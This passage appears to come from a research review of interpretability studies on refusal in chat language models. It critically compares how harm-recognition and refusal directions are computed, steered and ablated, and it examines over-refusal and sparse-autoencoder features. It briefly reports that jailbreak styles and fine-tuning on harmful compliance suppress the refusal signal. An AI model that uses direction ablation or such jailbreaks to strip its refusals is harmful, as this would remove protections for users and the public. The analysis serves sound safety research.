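In the first row, both directions come from small samples, so the correction divides 0.10 by √(0.92 × 0.77). In the other two rows, one direction comes from the full pool and has little noise, so the correction uses only the other direction's reliability. Joad and colleagues also averaged all their estimates of HR minus BC, and separately those of BR minus BC, which removes most of the noise without any formula. The cosine between the two averages was 0.12, the same as the corrected value, so noise does not explain the gap.

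The parallelogram test clearly fails. The corrected cosine between HR minus HC and BR minus BC is 0.32, but it would be 1 if there were a single refusal vector. The two directions would also have the same cosine with HR minus BC, but one has a cosine of 0.49 and the other 0.12.

Each pair shares a group, so neither of those two values is evidence that the pair has anything else in common. Three unrelated groups would give about 0.49. The BC prompts are a broad pool of ordinary requests, so their average is probably closer to the overall center. If it is a third as far from the center as the HR and BR averages, unrelated groups would give 0.1.

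One danger axis and one refusal axis cannot produce these results, even if the harmful requests that Gemma answered were mild and the benign ones it refused looked alarming. If the four groups differed only in apparent danger and in refusal, by any amounts, their averages would lie in a plane, as in the toy model. Among three directions in a plane, either the largest angle is the sum of the other two or all three add up to 360 degrees. The corrected cosines correspond to angles of 83, 61 and 71 degrees. The two smaller angles add up to 132 degrees, far more than 83, and all three add up to only 215. At least one more dimension must therefore separate the groups, which could be a second kind of refusal, subject matter or style.

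### Over-refusal does not match itself

Joad and colleagues repeated the comparison with directions from XSTest, a test set of unsafe requests and harmless ones that sound unsafe, so the source of the prompts changed as well as the sample. The cosine between the training-pool direction and its XSTest counterpart was 0.81 for HR minus HC, 0.70 for HR minus BC, and only 0.15 for BR minus BC.

The XSTest version of BR minus BC uses only 23 refused harmless prompts, so some of the shortfall is noise. But HR minus BC from the training pool still had a cosine of 0.53 with that XSTest direction. So Gemma's over-refusals on XSTest look more like its refusals of harmful requests than like its over-refusals in the training pool.

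The failed parallelogram is not good evidence that benign refusals as a class differ from harmful ones, because benign refusals differ just as much among themselves. HR minus HC has a cosine of 0.28 with BR minus BC, but BR minus BC computed on one dataset has a cosine of only 0.15 with the same difference computed on another. Joad and colleagues conclude that benign refusals occupy "a different and less stable direction", but these results support only the instability well. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), which ties over-refusal to the task at hand, also finds that over-refused prompts lie among the answered ones, far from the refused harmful ones.

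### Sorting by behavior also sorts by content

The main objection to the four-group design is that harmful requests are grouped by whether the model refuses or answers them, rather than assigned by the researcher, and the model's response depends on something in the request. The answered requests may be milder, better disguised, or about subjects that safety training neglected. HR minus HC then includes those differences along with refusal.

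This selection can make the parallelogram test too easy to pass, as in the last invented case above, even if the activations contain no separate refusal signal. Suppose a model rates danger from 0 to 10 and refuses anything above 6. If harmful requests are spread evenly from 4 to 10, the refused ones average 8 and the answered ones 5. If benign requests are spread evenly from 0 to 8, the averages are 7 and 3. HR minus HC and BR minus BC then reflect only danger, with lengths 3 and 4 and a cosine of 1. Selection on a single danger scale therefore cannot explain the low cosine in Gemma. Selection can lower the cosine only if it works differently for harmful and benign requests, for instance if disguise gets harmful requests answered and alarming words get benign ones refused.

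Zhao and colleagues drew their four groups of prompts from different datasets, so each group has its own topics and vocabulary, and a direction between any two groups includes those differences as well. Their models refused almost every request in AdvBench and JailbreakBench, two standard collections of plainly harmful prompts. To find harmful requests that the models would answer, the researchers had to add Sorry-Bench, which covers 44 categories of risk, including some that models often answer. The refused harmless prompts came from XSTest and included "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?" Most of the answered harmless prompts came from Alpaca.

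### Better matched sets

Using harmful prompts on both sides of the comparison partly separates refusing from recognizing harm. In *ALTSTEER*, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) built their refusal direction this way for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, computing HR minus HC at the last template token in every layer so that harmful content largely cancels.

Kwon and colleagues use the refusal direction to decide when to steer the model. At each layer they measure the cosine between a new prompt's activation and the direction, and if the average over all layers is positive, they steer the model toward a refusal followed by a safe alternative. In their comparison, this method intervened less often on ordinary mathematics questions than one rival method and detected more harmful prompts than another. That result is weak evidence about the matched foil, because the paper describes the signal for this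 comparison as built from harmful reference prompts and harmless Alpaca prompts. They also let the model sort the prompts, so the selection problem remains within the harmful half.

A closer comparison would pair each refused request with an answered one from the same source, on the same subject, of similar length and wording, and rated similarly dangerous by people or a separate model. The best candidates are requests that the model almost answered or almost refused. BR and BC can be matched the same way, for example by pairing a refused question about "killing" a computer process with an answered one.

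The closest match would be a single request that a model sometimes refuses and sometimes complies with. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, found such cases in models that write out a chain of thought before replying. They ran 1,946 prompts through four of these models, generating five chains per prompt and five answers per chain. For some prompts, the model refused in nearly every answer that followed one chain and complied in nearly every answer that followed another. Given a prompt about identity theft, one model always refused when it began its chain by noting that someone was asking how to commit the crime, but nearly always complied when it began by trying to figure out how someone might do it.

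But repeated sampling cannot supply matched activations at the template tokens. The model computes these activations before it samples any words, so they are identical on every run, and the difference of means between refused and answered runs of the same prompts is exactly zero. A difference appears only once the model has begun to write, and by then the written text differs too. Yamaguchi and colleagues computed their refusal directions from prompts that the models consistently refused and prompts that the models consistently answered, not from their mixed prompts.

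*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's refusals with its harmful replies to the same requests. The model first refuses a set of harmful prompts, then answers them after its refusal direction is ablated. The paper averages the activations over the first 32 tokens of the replies and subtracts the average for the harmful replies from the average for the refusals. This cancels the requests completely, but the replies still differ, so the resulting direction also separates the wording of an apology from that of, say, a hacking tutorial.

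### One contrast at two tokens

Zhao and colleagues noticed that models refuse less when the closing part of the chat template is missing. Without those tokens, the refusal rate on AdvBench fell from 100 to 85.3 percent for Llama-2-7B, from 96 to 58.9 percent for Llama-3-8B and from 98 to 81.3 percent for Qwen2-7B. Since the request is the same in both conditions, the template tokens evidently help produce the refusal. The researchers therefore suspected that the last token of the user's instruction might carry a judgment of harm, while the last token of the template might carry the decision to refuse. Activations at either token can draw on the whole instruction.

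They tested this with the four groups. At each token and layer they computed the average activations for HR and for BC, where content and outcome go together. They then took the groups where the two conflict, HC and BR, and measured whether each prompt's activation *h* was closer to one average or the other:

$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{HR}) - \cos(h, \mu_{BC})$$

A positive score groups the prompt with the refused harmful requests. If a token encodes harm, HC should score above zero and BR below. If it encodes refusal, the signs should be reversed.

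At the last instruction token, HC fell mostly on the harmful side and BR on the harmless side, in all three models and across layers. At the last template token the pattern reversed, with BR on the refusal side and HC on the compliance side. The reversal began in early layers for Llama 3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers for Llama 2. The researchers also tried the two tokens before the end of the instruction and every template token, but both groups were sorted by harm in all three models only at the last instruction token.

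These are group averages, and individual prompts don't all follow them. Zhao and colleagues used the score at the instruction token to build a detector, Latent Guard, which flags a request as harmful if its average score over the layers is positive. The table shows the share of requests it classified correctly in each of the two groups in conflict.

| Model | Harmful but answered | Harmless but refused |
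|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 93.9% | 100% |
| Llama 3 | 59.3% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2 | 54.6% | 91.6% |

For Llama 3 and Qwen2, the claim that the model recognizes harm in requests it goes on to answer holds on average, but for only a little over half of the individual requests, and random guessing would get 50 percent. The evidence that these models recognize over-refused requests as harmless is much stronger.

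Fine-tuning gives further evidence that refusing is separate from recognizing harm. Zhao and colleagues trained models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to answer new harmful requests, but the harm scores of those requests barely changed. Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, had mixed effects. Nonsense suffixes and role-play templates lowered the refusal score while the harm score often stayed high, but persuasive rewording sometimes lowered the harm score too. Chua and colleagues found a similar split in Llama-3.1-8B, where a role-play attack suppressed the refusal signal but not the harm signal, and a rewording attack did the reverse. The rewording result doesn't fit the labels well, because the refusal direction was active on prompts that the model answered.

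### The reply inversion task

Zhao and colleagues computed the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless instructions at each token. They call the difference at the last instruction token the harmfulness direction and the difference at the last template token the refusal direction. On Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was about 0.1. For comparison, the activations of refused instructions had an average cosine similarity of 0.57 with the refusal direction, and those of accepted instructions averaged −0.14.

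Adding either direction to harmless requests makes models refuse. On Llama 3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals 94 percent of the time at its best layer, and the refusal direction did so 100 percent of the time. The harmfulness direction was much weaker on the other two models. Refusal rates alone therefore do not show whether the directions do different things.

The researchers designed a task in which recognizing harm and refusing should lead to different answers. After each request, they appended a question asking whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". In ordinary use, a request that seems more harmful makes the model more likely to decline. In this task, it should make the model more likely to answer "Certainly", while a tendency to refuse should, by itself, make "No" more likely.

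| Request | Intervention | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless ("No" expected) | Add harmfulness | Changes to "Certainly" |
| Harmless | Add refusal | Mostly stays "No" |
| Harmless | Subtract refusal | Tends to become "Certainly" |
| Harmful ("Certainly" expected) | Subtract harmfulness | Changes to "No" |
| Harmful | Subtract refusal | Stays "Certainly" |

The answers moved as the researchers predicted on Qwen2, and the same pattern appeared with other wordings of the question and on Llama 3. The second row is weak evidence by itself, because the answer was already "No" and could not shift further that way. The third row is stronger evidence. Subtracting the refusal direction should not make a harmless request look more harmful, yet the answer moved to "Certainly", as one would expect if the direction controls whether the model says no but does not affect its judgment of harm.

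The two interventions also differed in which tokens they changed. Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the appended question. Adding the refusal direction there had almost no effect, so they added it to every input token, including the template. They do not report results for adding the harmfulness direction to every input token.

### Is it the token or the concept?

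Both of Zhao and colleagues' directions are close to HR minus BC. The harmful side of each came mainly from the same refused prompts in AdvBench and JailbreakBench, and the harmless side consisted of accepted prompts. The directions differ mainly in the token used, so their cosine of 0.1 does not compare two contrast sets. A single concept could also explain the low cosine. A model might represent a request as harmful at the end of the instruction, then copy that information to the template token and store it there along a new direction.

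We should expect a low cosine between directions read at these positions. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) measured how many dimensions activations effectively use at different tokens. At the template token where the model commits to a reply, activations used between 8 and 15 dimensions, out of thousands, in each of four models. At tokens within the content, they used more than 33 in the three models for which he gives figures. Directions read at such different places will tend to be nearly perpendicular whatever they represent, a result he calls "architecturally favored".

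Activations at the template token vary along so few dimensions that two unrelated directions often have a sizable cosine. Reblitz-Richardson estimated that 5% of unrelated pairs at this token would have a cosine above a threshold between 0.41 and 0.51, depending on the model. He did not study Gemma, but if its template token is similar, the cosine of 0.28 between HR minus HC and BR minus BC is within the range expected by chance.

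The reply inversion task answers part of the objection. Subtracting the direction at the template token pushed the answer toward "Certainly", and adding it did not. If that direction were the harm judgment encoded differently, the reverse should have happened, so it must carry something other than harm. The design cannot show whether harm is also present at the template token along some other direction, or whether the instruction token already holds an early plan to refuse.

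Answering those questions requires comparing two contrasts at the same token. Reblitz-Richardson did this with refusal and moral judgment, taking the moral-judgment direction from activations that precede approving and disapproving verdicts. The cosines between the two directions were 0.10 for OLMo-3, 0.08 for Llama-3.1 and 0.32 for Qwen2.5. He reads the first two as active separation, but they are better read as no detectable overlap, because chance values at this token are high.

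Chua and colleagues compare refusal and harm recognition over the same 32 reply tokens. Their harm direction is harmful replies minus benign replies, and their refusal direction is refusals minus harmful replies. At layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B, the two were nearly perpendicular, while each stayed aligned with its counterpart from the prompt. But because the harmful replies are added in one direction and subtracted in the other, three unrelated groups would give a cosine of about −0.5, so a cosine near zero is not a neutral result. The separation also depends on depth, since all four directions lay close to a single axis at layer 12. Studies of the same model and prompts could therefore find one concept if they used only a middle layer, but two if they used late layers.

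Work on the model's components is consistent with the findings of Zhao and colleagues. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) measures the two parts of each layer separately at a fixed token. It finds that early attention, which draws on other tokens, makes harm readable, while the feed-forward part writes the refusal signal. Harm was already readable before instruction training, and the feed-forward part wrote refusal more strongly and specifically afterwards. In a multilingual model, *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) finds that the activation change that accompanies refusal has a cosine of at most 0.10 with the harm direction at every layer. The harm signal peaks in the middle layers, while the refusal change keeps growing into the late ones.

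### Where the two studies disagree, and what they support

The two main studies seem to contradict each other about over-refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that at the last template token, refused harmless prompts lie closer to refused harmful prompts than to answered harmless ones. In Gemma, however, the difference between refused and answered harmless prompts (BR minus BC) is almost perpendicular to the difference between refused harmful and answered harmless prompts (HR minus BC), so refused harmless prompts lie hardly any further toward the refused harmful ones than answered harmless prompts do.

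The choice of prompts probably explains much of this. Zhao and colleagues took their refused harmless prompts from XSTest, and when Joad and colleagues did the same, BR minus BC had a cosine of 0.53 with the training pool's HR minus BC, instead of 0.10. XSTest prompts borrow the vocabulary of dangerous requests, so a model may well refuse both in the same way. The studies also used different models and slightly different template tokens, and no one has tested either difference separately.

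Together, these results suggest that recognizing harm and refusing are separable but not independent in chat models with seven to nine billion parameters. These models can refuse a request they represent as harmless and, less reliably, answer one they represent as harmful, but adding the harmfulness direction still causes refusals. HR minus BC at a template token is not a pure refusal direction, since it changes a great deal when the foil is harmful too. In a causal test consistent with these results, Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of the activations between 42 pairs of matched requests in OLMo-3 and found that refusal responded to a single harm direction, with no added effect from broader moral content.

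Zhao and colleagues call their result an "existence proof" and allow that models may encode harm and refusal in other, more entangled ways. Neither study shows whether refusals of harmful and benign requests share one mechanism. Finding out would require all four groups, matched for subject and apparent danger, with HR minus HC and BR minus BC computed at both tokens in the same model.

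## Do different kinds of refused request have different directions?

The comparisons so far mostly changed the foil, but a researcher can also keep the foil fixed and change the target set. For example, they might take the average activation for refused requests about weapons and for refused requests for legal advice, subtract the average for the same pool of answered requests from each, and check whether the two resulting directions agree. Using the same foil for both can raise the cosine between them.

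### Eleven target sets

Joad and colleagues used this design in their main experiment, with eleven target sets from four public datasets.

| Dataset | Kinds of request |
|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | Harmful requests in general |
| SorryBench | Hate speech; help with crimes; inappropriate topics; professional advice |
| CoCoNot | Harmful requests; requests that treat the model as a person; requests for abilities it lacks; incomplete requests; indeterminate requests, which are too ambiguous to answer |
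| XSTest | Unsafe requests |

Ten of the target sets share a foil, a pool of 430 harmless requests from WildGuardMix. XSTest has its own foil of harmless requests, many of which sound unsafe. The researchers computed each direction in Gemma-2-9B from 32 target prompts and 32 foil prompts, at the same layer and token as in their four-group experiment.

They call the XSTest set "over-refusal", but according to their appendix, its target side is built from XSTest's unsafe prompts. The counts fit the appendix's description, since 128 prompts remained on the target side after filtering and Gemma refused only 23 of XSTest's harmless prompts. This direction therefore concerns refusals of harmful requests, measured against an unusually well-matched contrast set.

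Joad and colleagues report that directions for different categories typically have cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, and they conclude that the directions are distinct. But only 18 of the 55 cosines in their full list are in that range, while 26 are higher and 11 are lower. Sampling noise explains little of the difference between categories, since directions from repeated samples of one category had average cosines of 0.96 to 0.99.

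Clustering split the directions into two groups, one for the seven safety sets, including XSTest and CoCoNot's harmful requests, and one for the other four CoCoNot sets, where the model lacks an ability or information. The directions for these four are called "capability directions" here. The averages below are calculated from the published cosines, with XSTest kept separate because of its foil.

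| Directions compared | Pairs | Average cosine | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two safety directions | 15 | 0.77 | 0.51 to 0.92 |
| Two capability directions | 6 | 0.64 | 0.46 to 0.80 |
| One safety, one capability | 24 | 0.47 | 0.13 to 0.72 |
| XSTest and a safety direction | 6 | 0.55 | 0.39 to 0.72 |
| XSTest and a capability direction | 4 | 0.12 | −0.06 to 0.24 |

### How much does the shared foil explain?

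Two directions that share a foil have a cosine of 0.5 even when their target sets are unrelated, provided the foil and both target sets are equally far from the overall center. The cosine between safety and capability directions averages 0.47, so their overlap could come entirely from their shared foil, the benign pool. Some of the overlap is real if the benign pool is closer to the center than the target sets are, but the cosines alone are not enough to determine whether it is.

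Much of the apparent overlap between the safety and capability directions seems to come from the shared foil and its source. The XSTest direction gives a rough check because it doesn't use that foil, and its average cosine with the capability directions is only 0.12. The WildGuardMix direction does use the foil, but its target prompts come from the same dataset, so anything peculiar to the dataset largely cancels. Its average cosine with the capability directions is 0.24, while the other five safety directions average 0.51.

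The WildGuardMix and XSTest directions have a cosine similarity of 0.63, even though they have no prompt set in common and each comes from comparing harmful with harmless requests within one dataset. This is the study's best evidence that refusals of harmful requests have something in common, although it could just be that the model recognizes harm in each case.

The shared foil cannot explain the two groups themselves. If the target sets were unrelated, the shared-foil formula would make every cosine a product of two numbers, one for each direction:

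$$\cos(v_j, v_k) = a_j a_k, \qquad a_k = \frac{\lVert f\rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert f\rVert^2 + \lVert t_k\rVert^2}}$$

Here *f* is the foil's offset and *t*ₖ is the offset of target set *k*. For any four directions, cos(1, 2) × cos(3, 4) would then equal cos(1, 3) × cos(2, 4). If directions 1 to 4 are WildGuardMix, help with crimes, indeterminate requests and unsupported requests, the first product is 0.734 × 0.795 ≈ 0.58 and the second is 0.310 × 0.480 ≈ 0.15. The target sets must therefore resemble each other within the groups, whatever the foil contributes.

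### Subject, source and reason for refusing

The resemblance may reflect a shared dataset style rather than refusal, since all four capability sets come from CoCoNot. Joad and colleagues point out that CoCoNot's harmful requests fall in the safety group. However, the direction from those requests has a higher cosine with each of the four capability directions than any other safety direction does. The source probably has some effect, though a smaller one than the kind of request.

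The researchers also checked whether subject matter could explain the differences. They had a language model label the subject of every prompt and merged the labels into 18 domains. No domain accounted for more than 12 percent of the prompts, and politics and law appeared in all eleven sets. They conclude that subject alone cannot explain the geometry. However, two sets can cover the same subjects in very different proportions, and a difference of means depends on those proportions. The check also leaves out length and phrasing, and incomplete requests are likely to differ from complete ones in both.

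In a second test, the researchers tried to change the kind of refusal while keeping the subject the same. They had a language model rewrite the 32 target prompts, for example by turning harmful requests into requests that need abilities a model lacks. They then rebuilt the direction from the new prompts, steered Gemma with it on 50 harmful requests, and counted the refusals that gave the intended reason.

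| Rewriting | Intended reason, unsteered | Intended reason, steered |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful to capability | 6 | 26 |
| Harmful to underspecified | 14 | 11 |
| Harmful to unsupported medium | 6 | 5 |
| Underspecified to harmful | 26 | 33 |
| Capability to harmful | 26 | 31 |
| Unsupported medium to harmful | 26 | 30 |

Only the first row shows a large change. The other gains, of four to seven responses out of 50, could easily be chance. The test also doesn't show whether rewriting the prompts mattered, because it compares steering with no steering rather than the rebuilt direction with the direction from the original prompts.

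### Steering with each direction

Joad and colleagues then steered three models with every direction on 200 prompts, 50 each from groups HR, HC, BR and BC. At the strengths in their main results, nearly every direction made the models refuse nearly everything. Gemma refused 92 to 100 percent of the harmful prompts and 93 to 100 percent of the benign prompts. The researchers describe this as a single control knob that any of the directions can turn.

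The main exception was the direction from incomplete requests. On Qwen-7B, it barely changed the rates of refusal and over-refusal, which ended at 50 and 47 percent.

These results are hard to interpret because a model that refuses everything gets the same score whichever direction caused it. Weaker settings are more informative. In Llama-3-8B at strength 1.0, refusal rose from a base of 0.44 to 0.56–0.60 with the safety directions, but only to 0.46–0.55 with the capability directions. Gemma shows a similar gap in over-refusal.

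| Direction (Gemma) | Strength | Refusal of harmful prompts | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with crimes | 30 | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| Hate speech | 30 | 0.98 | 0.65 |
| Treating the model as a person | 30 | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| Treating the model as a person | 60 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Unsupported requests | 60 | 0.95 | 0.69 |

Some capability directions thus need about twice the strength to produce roughly the same combination of refusal and over-refusal as the safety directions. In Llama, too, the capability directions at strength 1.0 resemble the safety directions at 0.5 to 0.75. Despite the ceiling problem, these results are still consistent with a single knob, if some directions turn it less than others at the same strength. Joad and colleagues make a similar point in an appendix, describing the near-identical behavior in their main results as the limit reached at high strength.

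The absolute levels in these tables may be unreliable. With four equal groups, both rates should be 0.50 before steering, but Llama's over-refusal rate starts at 0.26. Gemma's is 0.20 to 0.29 at the weakest steering strength, which would mean that steering toward refusal roughly halved over-refusal. The researchers may have used different prompts or scoring for these runs. Comparing directions at the same strength is safer, because any such difference probably affects all of them.

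The directions could also have the same effect on refusal without sharing a refusal mechanism. Ten of them are computed against the same answered requests, and moving a model away from its usual state for answering could itself cause refusals. The XSTest direction steers equally well with a different foil, which counts against this explanation, but that foil also consists of requests the model answers. A direction computed from harmless cooking questions against the same benign pool would be a useful control.

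### The same refusals for different reasons

The directions differ more clearly in the reasons the models give for refusing. When asked about stealing money from an old lady, the model steered with the direction for requests that treat it as a person replied that it is not a person and has no feelings. With the direction for incomplete requests, it replied that it could not understand the user. With the safety directions, it mostly replied that stealing is wrong or illegal.

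A language model sorted 25 steered responses per direction into five types. In Gemma, the directions for unsupported requests and for requests that treat the model as a person always produced responses that cited the model's own limits. The safety directions produced responses that gave safety or ethical reasons 56 to 100 percent of the time. The pattern was weaker in Llama, where steering with the "treating the model as a person" direction most often produced safety reasons, in 48 percent of responses.

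This does not show that the model has a separate refusal mechanism for each reason. Adding the direction for incomplete requests may make any prompt look incomplete to the model, which then responds as it normally does to such prompts. The refusals would then differ in style because the model recognizes different kinds of request, while the same mechanism produces them all.

### Ablation and a mislabeled row

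If refusal depends on one direction, removing that direction should stop every kind of refusal. Joad and colleagues report that ablating "the safety-derived direction" nearly eliminates refusals of harmful requests but leaves many capability refusals. In Gemma, 0 to 15 percent of refusals remained on each safety set and 34 to 45 percent on each capability set. Ablating the direction therefore also stopped more than half of the capability refusals, which suggests that the two kinds overlap considerably.

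However, another table in the paper seems to contradict this result. It compares the directions on a common pool of refused prompts, where the WildGuardMix direction, the obvious safety direction, stopped only 1.8 percent of Gemma's refusals. A "mixed-source" direction, built by taking prompts from each of the eleven sets in turn, did much better. The researchers take this as evidence of a shared core that no single source captures.

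The detailed results in the appendix do not support that reading. The figures are percentages of refusals that were stopped, and the names in quotation marks come from the paper.

| Direction removed | Qwen-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix set | 12.5 | 14.1 | 1.8 |
| All eleven single-source directions (range) | 0.9 to 91.8 | 14.1 to 39.8 | 0.0 to 14.1 |
| Mixed-source, 33 prompts (average of five samples) | 35.0 | 37.9 | 45.8 |
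| "Curated-32", from WildGuardMix alone | 87.1 | 60.5 | 75.8 |
| "Crisp", short questions refused plainly (average of five) | 51.4 | 65.5 | 78.9 |
| Main table's "mixed-source" row | 87.1 | 69.5 | 81.1 |

The main table's last row does not contain the results for the mixed-source direction. Its Qwen figure matches Curated-32, which uses a single dataset, and its Llama and Gemma figures match the best of five Crisp samples. The mixed-source directions are much weaker on average, and their results vary with the sample, from 16.8 to 63.8 percent on Qwen. They do better than any single-source direction on Gemma, but on Qwen the XSTest direction alone reaches 91.8 percent.

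A direction therefore doesn't need mixed sources to be effective. Curated-32 and the WildGuardMix set come from the same dataset, yet removing the Curated-32 direction stops 75.8 percent of Gemma's refusals, while removing the WildGuardMix direction stops 1.8 percent. Directions from repeated samples of WildGuardMix had an average cosine of 0.98, so such a large gap is hard to explain. Either the researchers' filtering of the prompts matters a great deal or some other setting differed. The "safety-derived direction" in the first test may also have been Curated-32, which would remove the contradiction.

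Steering could succeed where ablation fails even if refusal has a single mechanism. Suppose refusal depends only on how far an activation extends along one direction *q*, and an estimated direction *v* has cosine *c* with *q*. Steering by α*v* moves the activation by α*c* along *q*. If the activation's component along *v* comes entirely from *q*, ablating *v* removes a fraction *c*² of the component along *q*. With *c* = 0.5, steering works at half strength, but ablation removes only a quarter of that component. So if ablating a single-source direction only weakly reduces refusal, that is not good evidence for several mechanisms.

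Stronger evidence would be a pair of directions, one whose removal mainly stops safety refusals and one whose removal mainly stops capability refusals. The smaller model Qwen-1.8B comes close. Removing its XSTest direction stopped 89.8 percent of safety refusals and 52.2 percent of capability refusals, while removing its direction for indeterminate requests stopped 15.1 percent of safety refusals and 51.1 percent of capability refusals. In Gemma, removing the Curated-32 direction stopped 95.7 percent of safety refusals and 25.0 percent of capability refusals, but no direction had the reverse effect.

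The two groups may also contain different behaviors. The automatic classifier behind these figures counts some requests for clarification as refusals. In one example, a user asks where to take a friend for dinner and the model asks what food the friend likes. Some of the "refusals" that remain after ablation could be such questions, and we would not expect a mechanism for declining harmful requests to control them.

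### A shared core of features?

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to explain why steering with different directions has similar effects. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Each feature has its own direction, and people can often describe the text that activates it. The dictionary for each Gemma layer holds 16,384 features.

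For each target set, the researchers ranked features by how much more often they fired on refused harmful prompts than on answered benign ones. Steering Gemma with the average direction of the top ten features produced refusal rates of 71 to 100 percent, and over-refusal rose along with refusal. Randomly chosen features had much weaker and less regular effects.

They then compared the top 1,000 features of each set and concluded that about 880 appeared in all eleven lists. On this account, the directions combine the same shared features in different proportions, along with a smaller number of features specific to each kind of request.

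The figure of 880 features common to all eleven lists cannot be right. Any feature in all eleven lists is also shared by every pair, so the common set cannot be larger than the smallest overlap between two lists, which is 787, 767 and 731 features in the three layers studied. Even 731 would be far more than the about 61 features that two random lists of 1,000 would share.

But the cutoff of 1,000 may include too many features to support any conclusion about refusal. Few features fire on any one activation. Suppose only 200 features fire more often on a set's refused prompts than on its benign ones. The other 800 places on the list would mostly go to features that never fire on either kind of prompt, all tied at zero. If ties are broken in a fixed order, nearly the same 800 features would appear on every list, even if the 200 informative features were entirely different.

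The measured overlaps look suspicious for this reason. The XSTest and incomplete-request directions have a cosine of −0.06, but their lists at the same layer share 849 of 1,000 features. The shared benign pool is a less likely cause, because XSTest has its own foil and still shares 977 features with hate speech at that layer, the most of any pair.

The top ten features are better evidence for a core. The paper lists seven that recur across settings and thirteen that appear only for particular kinds of request. GPT-4 labeled each feature using the prompts that activate it most strongly. The recurring features include ones for harmful content and disinformation, and the specific ones include one for transcribing audio. Most of the labels describe requests, so the features may represent what the user asks for rather than the decision to refuse. The labels also depend on the data, since GPT-4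 labeled one recurring feature as being about harmful public messages when given prompts from all the datasets, but about unsupported media when given only prompts from CoCoNot.

### When every request is harmful

Zhao and colleagues report that refusal directions are similar across categories, which agrees fairly well with the eleven-set study once its capability sets are left out. Most of the difference between the two studies comes from their target sets. Zhao and colleagues used CatQA, a collection of harmful questions sorted by type of risk, so they compared only refusals of harmful requests. In Qwen2-7B, the refusal direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.89 with those of the other categories. In the eleven-set study, the four SorryBench directions in Gemma, which also come from one dataset of harmful requests, have an average cosine of 0.81 with one another.

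The harmfulness directions varied more, with an average cosine of 0.6 for the same category. Zhao and colleagues infer that the model represents different kinds of harm separately but refuses them all in much the same way. But the two averages are not directly comparable, because one comes from the last instruction token and the other from the last template token, where even unrelated directions often have sizable cosines.

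Their steering test is stronger evidence that different kinds of harm have different directions. It used the reply inversion task, in which the model says whether a request could cause harm. On requests involving hate, harassment or violence, subtracting that category's harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No" every time. The direction for adult content also worked every time, but the direction for political campaigning worked only 32 percent of the time, and the average of all the categories' directions worked 52 percent of the time.

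### Over-refusal across tasks

*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* varies the task instead of the type of harm. It gives Llama-3.1-8B harmless tasks with alarming content, such as translating a question about making chlorine gas. It reports that harmful requests share one refusal direction, while over-refusal has a different direction for each task. At layer 17, the average over-refusal direction has a cosine of 0.41 with the harmful-refusal direction. Both directions use answered benign prompts as the contrast set, so this overlap alone does not indicate a shared mechanism.

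The paper also concludes that over-refusal spans more dimensions than harmful refusal, based on how many principal components are needed to explain 80 percent of the variance among the refused prompts. The mix of tasks confounds this comparison. The over-refusal prompts come from several tasks, each with its own wording, and the paper finds that the task is the dominant feature of the middle layers. Prompts from a similar mix of tasks would need more components even if the model had answered all of them.

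The intervention results are more convincing. Ablating the harmful-refusal direction reduced harmful refusals from 68 to 20 percent and had a smaller effect on over-refusal. Steering adapted to the task eliminated over-refusal and disrupted harmful refusals less. These results do not conflict with the XSTest result of Joad and colleagues, because the two studies use "over-refusal" for different target sets. The "over-refusal" direction of Joad and colleagues came from unsafe prompts.

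### Is harm itself nearly one direction?

The disagreement about harmfulness is harder to dismiss. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) also used CatQA but found that directions for 55 kinds of harm lie almost along one line. For each kind, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier whose weights define a direction. Each probe learned to distinguish ten harmful prompts from the same ten safe Alpaca prompts. In all but one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a single component accounted for at least 95 percent of the squared length of the 55 directions.

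Sharing a contrast set would not normally be enough to produce such a high figure. With 55 unrelated target sets and offsets of equal length, the first component would account for about 51 percent. If the directions are equally long and every pair has the same cosine, reaching 95 percent requires a cosine of about 0.95. A cosine of 0.6, like the one Zhao and colleagues found in Qwen2, would give only 61 percent. Shah and colleagues needed lower thresholds to reach a single component in that model. But Zhao and colleagues also found clearly separated directions in Llama 3, a close relative of the model in which the probes nearly coincide.

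The baseline is a likely explanation. All the harmful prompts come from CatQA and all the safe ones from Alpaca, so every probe can use any difference between the two datasets, including format and phrasing. The probes were 90 percent accurate on held-out data from these datasets. On harmful requests and mathematics problems from two other collections, their combined accuracy averaged only 65 percent, where guessing would give about 50 percent.

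Even with a single dominant component, the model may store harm along more than one direction. After Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction, newly trained probes were still highly accurate. Ablating all 55 directions raised the share of safe responses only from 89 to 91 percent, and ablating the dominant direction alone had the same effect. The researchers take this match as support for a single dominant direction, but both changes were too small to show whether removing one direction is equivalent to removing all 55.

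The steering test from Zhao and colleagues fits poorly with the idea that harm categories share a single direction. Steering with the matching category's own direction changed all of the answers, while steering with the average of the categories' directions changed 52 percent. If the categories nearly shared one direction, the average should have worked about as well. The test covers only one category in one model, but it measures an effect on the model's judgment, whereas the probe result may largely reflect the difference between CatQA and Alpaca.

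## What is a refusal cone, and what does it add to comparison across foils?

Researchers computed nearly all the refusal directions discussed so far by subtracting one average from another, and learned only afterwards what each direction does to the model. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) instead specified the effect first and searched for directions that produce it. They found regions of directions that control refusal, which they call cones.

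### Lines, subspaces and cones

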